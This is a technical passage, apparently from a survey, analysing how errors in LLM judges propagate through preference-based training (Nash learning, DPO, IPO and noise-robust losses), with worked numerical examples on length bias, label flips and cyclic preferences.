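More training can make the policy worse. Suppose people prefer a to b with probability 0.55, while the judge prefers b to a with the same probability. People and the judge both prefer either response to a gibberish response c with probability 0.95. The policy starts with 10% on a, 10% on b and 80% on c. With η = 1, the true gap falls from 0.73 to 0.067 in 16 rounds, mostly because the gibberish disappears. It then climbs back towards 0.10 as b slowly replaces a. The gap computed from the judge's preferences falls the whole time, so developers who relied on the judge alone would see no reason to stop.

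### The average policy and the last policy

The guarantee above covers the average policy, but developers normally release the final policy. To use the average, they would have to save every policy produced during training. For an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, 920 copies take up about 15 terabytes.

In a cycle, the last policy can be much worse than the average. Suppose the judge's Nash policy π̂ mixes all three responses of a cycle. Each response then wins exactly half the time against π̂, so π̂ wins half the time against π_t. Averaging the logarithm of the update over responses from π̂ gives

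average change in ln π_t(y) = η/2 − ln Z_t.

The exponential function is convex, so ln Z_t is at least η/2 and the change is never positive. The KL divergence from π̂ to the current policy therefore rises in every round unless the policy is already at π̂. The policy spirals outwards, and only its average over the rounds settles near the middle.

A KL penalty towards the reference policy can stop the spiral. INPO's full update is

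π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η r_t(y)),

so each round also pulls the policy part of the way back to π_ref. Zhang and colleagues assume exact win rates and require that |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| never exceeds some number B during training. The average policy's gap in the penalised game then falls in proportion to 1/√T. For the last policy, with a learning rate of 2/(τ(t+2)) in round t, they prove

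KL(π̂ ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T+1)), where C = max(Bτ, 1).

From here on, π̂ is the judge's penalised Nash policy. The τ² in the denominator makes this guarantee weak in practice. Even with C = 1 and τ = 0.0025, the largest KL weight that Nan and colleagues used, the bound takes about five million rounds to fall to 1.

Nash Mirror Prox, from Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, converges much faster. Each round has two steps. The method first improves the current policy against itself, which gives a preview of where the opponent is heading. It then goes back to the current policy and updates it against the improved opponent. For τ ≤ ½ and exact steps, the last policy satisfies

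KL(π̂ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 + 2τ)^(−T)/(2τ).

The bound shrinks by a constant factor each round, which is called linear convergence. At τ = 0.1 it falls to 0.001 in 47 rounds, while INPO's bound takes about 3.2 million. Both methods converge to the same policy, π̂. The KL terms are identical in the judge's game and the true one, so the true gap in the penalised game is still at most the gap under the judge plus 2ε.

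A language model can't carry out these steps exactly. Tiapkin and colleagues show that if each step gets the log-probabilities right to within ν, up to a constant, the best opponent's advantage in the penalised game ends up at most 4√ν/τ. Keeping this below 0.1 at τ = 0.1 requires ν to be below about six millionths. Applying this formula to the judge's error, as if it were another inexact step, gives a far too pessimistic bound. With ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, each step could be off by about 0.08, so the bound would be more than 11, compared with 0.05 from the direct argument.

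In an experiment with Gemma-2B, Nash Mirror Prox beat three other methods, with win rates of 64.0% against Nash-MD, 56.1% against online DPO and 52.9% against online IPO. The judge used in training also picked the winners, so these win rates show improvement by that judge's preferences but don't show whether people would agree.

Convergence of the last policy can also be guaranteed without a penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, a variant of the exponential update that uses recent win rates to anticipate the next ones. It proves that the last policy eventually converges linearly if some Nash policy gives every response a positive probability. This condition is demanding for language, because every response, including gibberish, would have to win exactly half the time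 against that Nash policy. The condition also fails whenever one response beats all the others. Since training uses the judge's preferences, one misjudged pair can make it fail by removing a cycle. Even when the condition holds, the bound on the initial phase grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the Nash policy. With 100 responses, that probability is at most 0.01, which contributes a factor of at least 10¹².

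### Faster algorithms reach the same floor

Optimistic mirror descent gives the fastest convergence for the average policy. It updates the policy using last round's win rates as a forecast for the next round, then corrects the update once the actual win rates are known. The policy changes little between rounds, so the forecast is usually good. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called ONPO and proves that the average policy's gap falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. The proof assumes exact win rates and no KL penalty. The paper's implementation returns the last policy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

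ONPO's stated bound is 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. The 1/T rate is correct, but the constant is too small when D is large. For example, if 100 responses start out equally likely and one always beats the others, ONPO's learning rate of ½ raises the log-odds of the winning response by only a quarter per round. The average policy's gap is then about 18/T, while the formula gives 8.6/T. Hosseini and colleagues, who apply a similar optimistic update to N sampled responses, choose a number of rounds that corresponds to a total regret of 2 ln N + ½. For 100 responses this allows a gap of 19.4/T, which is consistent with the 18/T in the example.

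The table uses that figure for the optimistic method and keeps ε at 0.05:

| Rounds | Bound on the true gap, exponential weights | Bound on the true gap, optimistic update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 920 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The optimistic method's two terms are equal after about 194 rounds instead of 920, but both columns end at 0.10. Using a faster algorithm therefore saves computation without reducing the judge's errors.

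An experiment by Hosseini and colleagues is consistent with this. They compared the optimistic update with an exact solution of the judge's game over 64 sampled responses, which has no regret. Solving the game more precisely made little difference to quality, at least as a separate LLM judge measured it. Against reference answers on three datasets, the exact solution scored 73.5%, 68.8% and 48.8%, and the optimistic update scored 73.1%, 67.8% and 46.7%. With 100 prompts per dataset, differences this small could be chance.

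The guarantees for the different methods compare as follows:

| Method | Game | Policy covered | Progress on the judge's game | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | No penalty | Average | Gap falls as 1/√T | Exact win rates |
| INPO | KL penalty | Average | Gap falls as 1/√T | Exact win rates, bounded log-ratios |
| INPO, falling learning rate | KL penalty | Last | KL divergence falls as 1/(τ²T) | Exact win rates, bounded log-ratios |
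| ONPO | No penalty | Average | Gap falls as 1/T | Exact win rates, fixed judge |
| Nash Mirror Prox | KL penalty | Last | KL divergence falls as (1 + 2τ)^(−T) | Exact steps, τ ≤ ½ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | No penalty | Last | Linear after an initial phase | Exact win rates, a Nash policy that uses every response |

### Sampling noise and missing responses

All the rates in the table assume exact win rates, but in real training these are estimated from a limited number of verdicts. The resulting noise does much less harm than bias, because random errors in different rounds largely cancel in the sum that defines regret. With exponential weights, estimating each response's win rate from m independent verdicts per round multiplies the regret term by at most 1 + 1/√m on average. In the example with 100 responses, the bound at T = 10,000 rises from 0.13 to 0.16 with one verdict per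 response, and to 0.14 with sixteen. In every case the bound approaches 0.10 as T grows, because extra verdicts don't change the judge's bias.

Noise harms the optimistic method more because its forecast relies on the last round, whose random errors don't recur. The 1/T convergence rate also doesn't automatically apply when win rates are estimated from a few verdicts.

This calculation also assumes that every response gets a verdict in every round. With a language model, the judge only compares responses that somebody has sampled. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO, with n pairs per round, keeps a large gap with probability at least 1 − δ for as long as

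4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ)).

At τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that allows about 1.8 billion pairs without progress, because the policy almost never produces the responses that would expose its weakness. Even a perfect judge wouldn't help, since it would almost never be given those responses to compare.

ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ by training a separate explorer policy to find opponents about which the existing comparisons give little information. However, the version with the guarantee needs about a million judge queries in round 100 alone. A version with fewer queries compares each sampled response with just four others.

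Nan and colleagues tested INPO and the less compute-intensive version of the exploring method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. When they raised the learning rate eightfold and cut the KL weight to a quarter, INPO's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark fell from 53.7% to 30.2%, below the untrained model's 34.8%. The exploring method's win rate rose from 52.0% to 58.3%. Exploration may deserve only part of the credit, because the method also includes a term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. Exploration also has a drawback when the judge is imperfect, because it leads to unusual responses, on which the judge may be less accurate.

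### Judges that change between rounds

If developers replace the judge or edit its prompt during training, the bound depends on the mean of ε_t. For example, if the error is 0.05 for 9,000 rounds and 0.25 for the next 1,000, the mean is 0.07 and the floor is 0.14. This floor applies to the average policy. The last policy, which was trained on the worse judge for the final 1,000 rounds, may have a larger gap.

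Switching judges during training can do better than their mean error suggests, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose people prefer the short answer with probability 0.6, and two judges put it at 0.75 and 0.45. Training on the second judge alone would lead to the long answer. If the judges alternate, two rounds raise the log-odds of the short answer by (0.25 − 0.05)η = 0.2η, exactly as a perfect judge would. Each judge is off by 0.15, so the bound allows a gap of 0.30, but the true gap goes to zero. The errors would not cancel if both judges favoured long answers. But switching judges hurts the optimistic method, because its forecast relies on the next round's preferences resembling the last round's.

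Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse training with M imperfect sources, which may be people or models. In each of T rounds, every source compares a new response with one from a fixed reference policy. A source's probabilities may be wrong in any round, but its errors must add up to no more than a budget ω:

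Σ_t |p_t^m − p_t*| ≤ ω for every source m.

p_t^m is source m's probability that the new response is better, and p_t* is the true probability. Their algorithm's regret is at most √(T/M) + ω, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the problem's complexity. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of √(T/M) and ω.

More sources therefore reduce noise but not shared bias. The proof that ω is unavoidable uses two responses. One beats the reference with probability ½ + ω/T and the other with probability ½, but every source reports ½ for both. The verdicts don't show which response is better, so on average the learner picks the worse one half the time and loses about ω/2 over the run.

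The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which its current model is uncertain, so a few biased verdicts can't distort the model much. A standard method that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can have a regret of order ω√T. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 50, the algorithm's regret is of order 100, or 0.01 per round, while the standard method's can be of order 5,000, or 0.5 per round. The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true value is higher.

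The guarantee for an LLM judge depends on whether the budget stays small as training goes on. A fixed judge that is off by 0.05 in every round uses up a budget of 0.05T over T rounds, so the average regret can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of 0.05, which is the same kind of floor as before. The result is also narrower than the preference-game bound. Shi and colleagues assume that true preferences follow a reward through a known formula such as Bradley-Terry, which rules out cycles, and they measure regret by the win rate against the fixed reference policy. Under general preferences, a policy that does well against one reference may still lose to other opponents.

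### A model that rewards itself

Developers sometimes let the model being trained judge its own responses. If the judge and the policy share weights, each update changes both. The bound with the mean of ε_t still holds, but nothing in the update keeps ε_t small. The game also changes with the judge, so there may be no single Nash policy for training to approach. Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge keeps the game fixed, but the copy retains the original model's biases.

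Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a convergence guarantee for a simplified version of self-rewarding training. No prompt asks the model which response is better. The reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, log π_t(y | x), so the model rewards whatever it was already likely to produce. If each round maximises this reward exactly, with a KL penalty of weight b towards the current policy, the solution is

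π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1 + 1/b).

Each round raises all the probabilities to the same power and rescales them, so the ranking of the responses never changes. The policy converges to the starting model's most likely response.

Real training uses n sampled pairs per round, and sampling errors can change which response is most likely. The theorem therefore concerns the final model's own favourite, y_T*(x). Up to constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the model gives this response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

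(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that any policy during training gives its most likely response on any prompt. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. κ₀ is the average of 1/π₀(y₀* | x), which is large when the starting model gives even its most likely response a low probability.

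Fu and colleagues argue that self-rewarding succeeds because the last term shrinks exponentially with T, so the effect of a poor starting model soon fades. But c covers every round, including the start, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c and the last term is never larger than 1/√c. Shrinking that term can therefore at most halve the bound, and a starting model that gives its favourite response a low probability still weakens the guarantee by lowering c. If the favourite is a 100-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token, 1/√c is about 194. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 1 only with nearly four million pairs per round.

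The theorem's target is a policy that almost always gives its own most likely response, whether or not people like that response. The true preference function P* does not appear in the theorem, so the final guarantee doesn't measure how well the policy fits it. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are not aimed at fitting an external true preference either.

Suppose the starting model gives the long answer 60% of the time and the short one 40%, while 70% of people prefer the short one. With b = 1 and exact updates, the long answer's probability rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds. The true duality gap grows from 0.24 to 0.40, even though training succeeds by the theorem's standard. If 70% of people preferred the long answer instead, the same four rounds would shrink the gap from 0.16 to almost zero.

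## What happens when judge labels are turned into a scalar reward

The 2ε bound and the convergence results built on it apply to methods that use the judge's win probabilities as payoffs. Much preference training instead fits a Bradley-Terry model to the labels, which gives each response a single score, either in a separate reward model or, with DPO, in the policy. With these methods, a judging error of a few percentage points can change the policy a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how one-sided the comparison is.

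### From probabilities to log-odds

Suppose people prefer y to y' with probability p, and the judge's soft labels put it at p + δ. A Bradley-Terry reward reproduces a probability as a difference in scores, and the difference that does so is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For small δ, the error in the reward difference is therefore about

δ/(p(1 − p)).

The error in the reward difference is four times δ at an even split, but it grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The policy's log-ratio, log(π(y)/π(y')), is the reference policy's log-ratio plus the reward difference divided by β, so the error in the reward difference is also divided by β.

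The table follows an error of four percentage points through both steps, with β = 0.1.

| True preference | Judge's estimate | Error in log-odds | Error in the policy's log-ratio | Odds off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 16.5 | 15 million |

For the last row the approximation would give 4.0 instead of 1.65, because p(1 − p) changes quickly near 1.

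An error that changes the trained policy's odds by a factor of 15 million may still do no harm. If the reference policy π_ref gives both responses equally often, the trained policy gives the better one practically always, whether the judge puts the preference at 0.99 or 0.95. The error matters when the better response is much less probable under π_ref. Suppose the better response has 100 tokens, each on average about 1.4 times less probable under π_ref than its counterpart in the worse response. Its log-probability is then 35 lower. A reward difference based on 0.99 adds 46, which makes the better response the more probable one. A reward difference based on 0.95 adds only 29, and the trained policy gives the better response 0.4% of the time.

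Small errors on comparisons with an obvious winner can also cause large errors on pairs the judge never saw. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider three responses i, j and k, where the data give i a 0.99 chance of beating k, and k a 0.02 chance of beating j. Under Bradley-Terry, i then has a 0.67 chance of beating j. If the model learns a value one percent too low for the first pair (0.9801), i's chance of beating j falls to 0.50. If it learns a value one percent too high (0.9999), that chance rises to 0.995 (the paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995).

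Xu and Kankanhalli also calculate how common such sensitivity is. If the two known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula implies that the third would change more than twice as fast as the first in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3%. Probabilities from real judging are less evenly spread. When several good responses have been compared only with an obviously bad one, all the probabilities are close to 1, and the ranking of the good responses depends on differences as small as 0.98 versus 0.99, which no judge can be trusted to get right.

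### Using the win probability itself

The amplification comes from the log-odds, so one remedy is to leave them out. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, study a family of objectives that apply a function Ψ to the win probability:

E[Ψ(P̂(y ≻ y'))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y' from a fixed policy μ.

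If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as DPO's, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the method is identity preference optimisation (IPO), with the solution

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P̂(y ≻ μ)/τ).

If a judge's uniform error is ε, each win rate changes by at most ε, so the log-ratio of two responses changes by at most 2ε/τ, however one-sided the comparison is. When there are only two responses and μ produces them equally often, the preference adds (p − ½)/τ to their log-ratio. At τ = 0.1, an error of 0.04 in p then shifts the log-ratio by 0.4 for every pair in the table.

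Using the same number for τ and β, however, makes IPO look better than it should. Near an even split, the log-odds are about four times p − ½, so IPO needs τ = 0.025 to respond to a weak preference as strongly as DPO does at β = 0.1. At τ = 0.025, IPO's error is 1.6 in every row, the same as DPO's in the first row and about a tenth of DPO's in the last.

The difference is greatest with hard labels, because DPO keeps widening the margin between the winner's and loser's log-ratios, whatever the value of β. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, give the example of a judge that scores one response 9 and another 8. If the data contain only that comparison, the policy that minimizes DPO's loss never gives the second response, although it is nearly as good. A noisy judge might easily reverse the scores, and the policy would then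 never give the better response. IPO's squared loss instead reaches its minimum when the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's by 1/(2τ), which is 5 at τ = 0.1.

A separate reward model can reduce the problem, because it usually doesn't fit every label exactly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that DPO lacks this safeguard and may settle on a single response. When μ is the current policy instead of a fixed one, IPO's solution satisfies the same equation as the penalised Nash policy, so the stability results for the preference game apply.

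IPO limits how much any verdict can change the policy, which reduces the harm from wrong verdicts but also the benefit from correct ones. In the example where the better response started 35 behind, IPO at τ = 0.025 adds at most 20, so that response would stay behind even with a perfect judge.

### Randomly flipped labels

So far the judge has misjudged particular pairs. A simpler kind of error is a label that comes out backwards at random. Let η now be the flip rate, the probability that this happens, and assume it is the same for every pair. A true preference p then appears in the labels as

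(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2η)(p − ½).

If the judge flips each label with probability η = 0.2, a preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74. As long as η is below one half, flips move probabilities towards ½ but never past it, so the order of the responses stays the same.

| True preference | Preference in the labels, η = 0.2 | True reward difference | Reward difference from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
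| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Strong preferences shrink the most, and the reward difference between two compared responses cannot exceed log((1 − η)/η), which is 1.39 here. The policy therefore stays closer to the reference policy than it should, much as if β were larger.

In the preference game, flipping labels with probability η < 1/2 turns every payoff P* into η + (1 − 2η)P*, which leaves the Nash policy unchanged when there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty of weight τ, training on flipped labels gives exactly the same policy as training on correct labels with weight τ/(1 − 2η), so developers who knew η could cancel the effect of the flips by multiplying τ by 1 − 2η.

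No value of β does this for a Bradley-Terry reward, because label flips shrink the reward differences by unequal amounts. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, and therefore A to C with probability 0.988 under Bradley-Terry. Flipping 20% of the labels changes these probabilities to 0.74, 0.74 and 0.79. The first two imply reward differences of 1.05 each, which would put A ahead of C by 2.09, but the third implies a difference of only 1.34. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives each of the first two pairs a difference of 0.82, down from 2.20 before the flips. Flips therefore add noise to a Bradley-Terry fit and also produce preferences that the model can't represent.

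### Losses that correct for flips

If developers know the flip rate, they can build it into DPO's loss. Write L(w, l) for the ordinary loss when the label names w as the winner and l as the loser. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes in the loss for the reversed label:

(1 − η) L(w, l) + η L(l, w).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead. Their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

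[(1 − η) L(w, l) − η L(l, w)] / (1 − 2η).

This works because the average loss equals the loss for a correct label. Suppose the correct label is that a is preferred to b. The label is right with probability 1 − η, and L(a, b) then has weight 1 − η before the division by 1 − 2η. The label is wrong with probability η, and L(a, b) then has weight −η before the same division. The average weight on L(a, b) is therefore ((1 − η)² − η²)/(1 − 2η), which equals 1, and the weights on L(b, a) cancel.

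The same calculation shows that cDPO moves the target in the wrong direction. Label flips have already lowered it from 0.9 to 0.74, and mixing in the reversed loss amounts to flipping a second time, which lowers it again to 0.64. This may still help when there is so little data that DPO would overfit, because cDPO stops raising a pair's probability once it reaches 1 − η. With plenty of data, it only shrinks the reward further.

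rDPO has drawbacks of its own. On a pair with one label, DPO's push fades as the policy comes to agree, but rDPO's never falls below η/(1 − 2η), or one third at η = 0.2, so the policy can keep moving on the strength of a single label that may be wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies and good coverage by the reference policy, the error from limited data grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η). Matching the accuracy of clean labels therefore takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at η = 0.2, and 25 times as many at η = 0.4.

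Both losses need a value for the flip rate η, which can't be determined from the labels alone. A frequency of 0.74 in the labels could mean a true preference of 0.9 with 20% flips, 0.8 with 10%, or 0.74 with none. If η is set too high, the corrected preference can exceed 1, and rDPO then pushes the reward difference towards infinity. For example, correcting an accurate 0.9 for 20% flips gives (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 1.17. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their proofs and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. One could also estimate η from the judge's mistakes on pairs where people are unanimous, but a judge probably makes fewer mistakes there than on close calls.

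Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared these losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They flipped 10% to 30% of about 20,000 preference labels at random and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each policy to one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, averaged over three runs.

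| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The first three rows are in the order the calculation predicts, but rDPO recovers only part of the loss even though it has the correct flip rate.

The last two methods don't need the rate, because they assess each label by how strongly the policy contradicts it. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit and gives every comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The weight stays at 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label. A comparison with a weight of one half has no influence, and one with a lower weight counts as if its label were flipped. PLC-DPO sorts pairs by the policy's margin and blends the losses for a correct label,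 a flipped label and a tie.

Finding the flipped labels doesn't seem to explain why these methods work. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly, so flipped pairs received no more than their share. RW-DPO applied 26% to 51% of its correction to flipped pairs, yet the two methods did equally well. Both also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%. Some of the gain may come from handling noise that was already in the dataset, or from a general reduction in overfitting.

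Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on detecting flipped labels. When the true preference p for a pair is above one half, even someone who knows p and thinks a flip is as likely as not has a 1 − p chance of misjudging whether the label was flipped. For p = 0.6, that chance is 40%. Catching every flip among 20,000 labels would require p to be around 0.99995 for every pair.

A judge's mistakes are rarely spread evenly across pairs, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability vary from one example to the next. Luo and colleagues point out that its estimates are reliable only if its model of the flips is correct. In their own simulations, they fitted a linear reward to labels whose flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. rDPO, which assumes a single flip rate, reduced the overall error from 0.67 to 0.56 by restoring some of the reward's lost strength.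 But the reward's direction was still about 0.59 radians from the truth, the same as with DPO, compared with 0.15 when the labels were correct. RW-DPO reduced the angle only to 0.57.

### A bonus for length

Errors tied to a feature do the most damage when they always favour the same side. Suppose two features describe a response, the number of correct points it makes and its length in hundreds of words. People care only about the points, while the judge adds half a point for every hundred words:

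r*(y) = points, r̂(y) = points + 0.5 × length.

Suppose response A makes three correct points in 100 words, and response B makes two in 400. People prefer A with probability σ(3 − 2) = 0.73. The judge scores A at 3.5 and B at 4.0, so it prefers B with probability σ(4.0 − 3.5) = 0.62.

These labels fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. With enough data, a reward model will learn r̂ exactly and predict the judge's labels on new pairs as well as any model could, so the training statistics won't reveal a problem. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways for a reward to be misspecified. Either no difference in rewards can reproduce the preferences, or the chosen model can't represent the right reward. Neither applies here, and although their method improves the fit with a second, more flexible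 preference model, that model will learn the same bonus if it is trained on the same judge's labels.

Collecting more labels from this judge makes the problem worse. The table compares it with a judge that has no length bonus but flips 20% of its labels at random. Each column gives the probability that a majority of independent verdicts on A and B will favour B, the worse response.

| Number of verdicts | Random flips | Length bonus |
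|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 62% |
| 25 | 8% | 90% |
| 101 | 0.2% | 99% |

More data corrects the mistake when the judge flips labels at random, but with the length bonus it only removes the chance of getting the right answer through noise. A policy with β = 0.1 that starts from an even split between A and B and is trained on the learned reward r̂ gives B 99.3% of the time. If it were trained on people's own preferences, it would give A more than 99.9% of the time.

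The bonus also applies to responses outside the pairs in the data. With the same number of correct points, each additional hundred words multiplies a response's odds by e⁵, about 148. A 1,000-word response with no correct points scores 5.0, higher than both A and B, even though people would prefer A to it 95% of the time. Only the KL penalty keeps the policy from producing it.

rDPO can't repair this. To turn 0.73 into 0.38, random flips would have to affect 77% of the labels, and rDPO works only below 50%. If the longer response were instead the better one, by one point and 300 words, the judge would raise 0.73 to 0.92, and flips can never strengthen a preference. RW-DPO has a different difficulty. It trusts the policy's first fit, which has already absorbed the bonus, so the labels it is most likely to doubt are the ones that favour a good short answer. Telling a bonus from real quality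 takes outside information, such as human labels.

### A robustness claim for judged utilities

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* seems to give a stronger guarantee. It uses a small language model to score chains of mathematical reasoning between 0 and 1, then trains with DPO on pairs built from the scores. An appendix keeps the earlier assumption that each score Ũ is within δ of the true utility U, and adds the assumption that the errors are independent across chains. According to a remark there, the DPO policy then stays within O(δ) of the best policy in KL divergence.

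The remark can be checked directly. The best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(U/β) and the trained one to π_ref · exp(Ũ/β), so their log-ratio is (Ũ − U)/β plus a constant. Errors of at most δ keep it within a band of width 2δ/β. By Hoeffding's lemma, which also gave the regret bound for self-play,

KL divergence ≤ (2δ/β)²/8 = δ²/(2β²).

For a fixed β and small δ, the bound is tighter than O(δ), but it includes a factor of 1/β² that the O notation omits. The paper estimates δ at about 0.17, which gives a bound of 0.014 at β = 1 and 1.4 at β = 0.1. If two chains are equally good and the judge scores one 0.17 too high and the other 0.17 too low, the policy at β = 0.1 produces the overrated chain 97% of the time instead of half.

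The policy can change this much without losing much utility. By the same argument as for the 2ε bound, the trained policy falls short of the best by at most 2δ in the penalised objective, whatever the value of β. This bound assumes accurate scores, so it avoids the amplification near 0 and 1. The appendix works from win probabilities instead, where a small error in probability guarantees a small error in the reward only because utilities between 0 and 1 keep every win probability between 0.27 and 0.73.

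Both bounds hold even if the errors are not independent, but the appendix's formal theorem on the number of samples assumes independence. The judge scores each chain repeatedly and averaging removes the error, which takes extra samples proportional to Nδ²/ϵ² for N problems and a target accuracy of ϵ. For 450 problems and a target of 0.05, the paper's estimate is about 5,200 extra samples on top of 10,800. A length bonus violates the independence assumption because it raises the scores of all long chains together, and no amount of averaging removes it.

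The estimate of δ has the same weakness. The judge scored 200 chains five times each, and δ is twice the standard deviation of 0.087. A judge that added an undeserved 0.3 to every long chain's score each time could still have δ = 0. The paper's better evidence against a large bias is that the scores correlate at 0.85 with correctness or expert ratings and at only 0.23 with length. These correlations make a strong length bonus unlikely, but they don't show that the error is at most 0.17 for every chain.

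The guarantee also assumes that labels are random, with the better chain winning with probability σ(U − U'). In the training pairs, however, the higher-scoring chain is always the winner. With these hard labels, DPO's loss can push the reward difference past the difference in utility. The labels can also be wrong when the two scores are less than 2δ = 0.34 apart, and 55% of the pairs in the second phase of training had margins below 0.30.

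### Forcing a cycle into one score

Scores can reproduce a consistent bias, such as a length bonus, but not the cyclic preferences that some judges have, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), two older judges compared answers from sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 4% of prompts when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were cyclic on 21% to 23% of prompts regardless of the quality gap. Position bias caused some, but not all, of the cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also found fewer cycles with a stronger judge, GPT-4o, than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

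If people's preferences are consistent and the cycles are the judge's mistakes, fitting a single score to the judge's verdicts may help, because it averages the mistakes out. When Xu, Ruis and their co-authors averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, no cycles remained among the 20 models they ranked. Bradley-Terry scores from a full round of comparisons had a rank correlation of 96.4% with human rankings, slightly higher than the 95.0% for win rates against one fixed model. This averaging over prompts isn't available in training, because the policy learns what to answer on each prompt separately.

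When people's own preferences are cyclic, a single score discards information needed to find a good policy. In the earlier two-to-one cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, accurate labels on equal numbers of comparisons give all three the same score. If the judge overstates the preference for A over B by 0.04, A's score rises by 0.053 and B's falls by the same amount. At β = 0.1, a policy that started with equal probabilities moves to 52% A, 18% B and 30% C, and its true duality gap is 0.11. As β approaches zero, the policy always answers A and the gap reaches one third.

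The same error does far less harm in the preference game. The judge's Nash policy shifts slightly, to 31% A, 31% B and 38% C, with a true gap of 0.025. The 2ε bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.08 here, which the policy trained on scores exceeds at both values of β. The game includes the preference for C over A, so a policy that leans towards A loses to C more often. A reward model gives each option only a single score, so A's tiny lead counts equally against B and C.

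Scores fitted to cyclic preferences also depend on which pairs the judge compares. If the data contain no comparisons of A with C, accurate labels on the other two pairs give A a score 0.69 higher than B's and B a score 0.69 higher than C's. Bradley-Terry then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. The policy learns to answer A almost every time, even though the judge made no errors.

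## Why a small average error can permit a large loss

The 2ε guarantee depends on the judge's largest error on any pair of responses, and no test can measure that error. Developers can measure the judge's average error on pairs from the reference policy, but training changes how often each pair comes up. Training favours the responses that the judge overrates, and some of these may have been so rare under the reference policy that they hardly affected the average.

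Suppose the reference policy gives 1,000 different responses to a prompt, each with probability 0.001. One of them, z, is a confident but wrong answer. People prefer z to any other response only 25% of the time, but the judge estimates 75%. The other 999 responses are equally good, and the judge correctly rates every pair of them as a tie.

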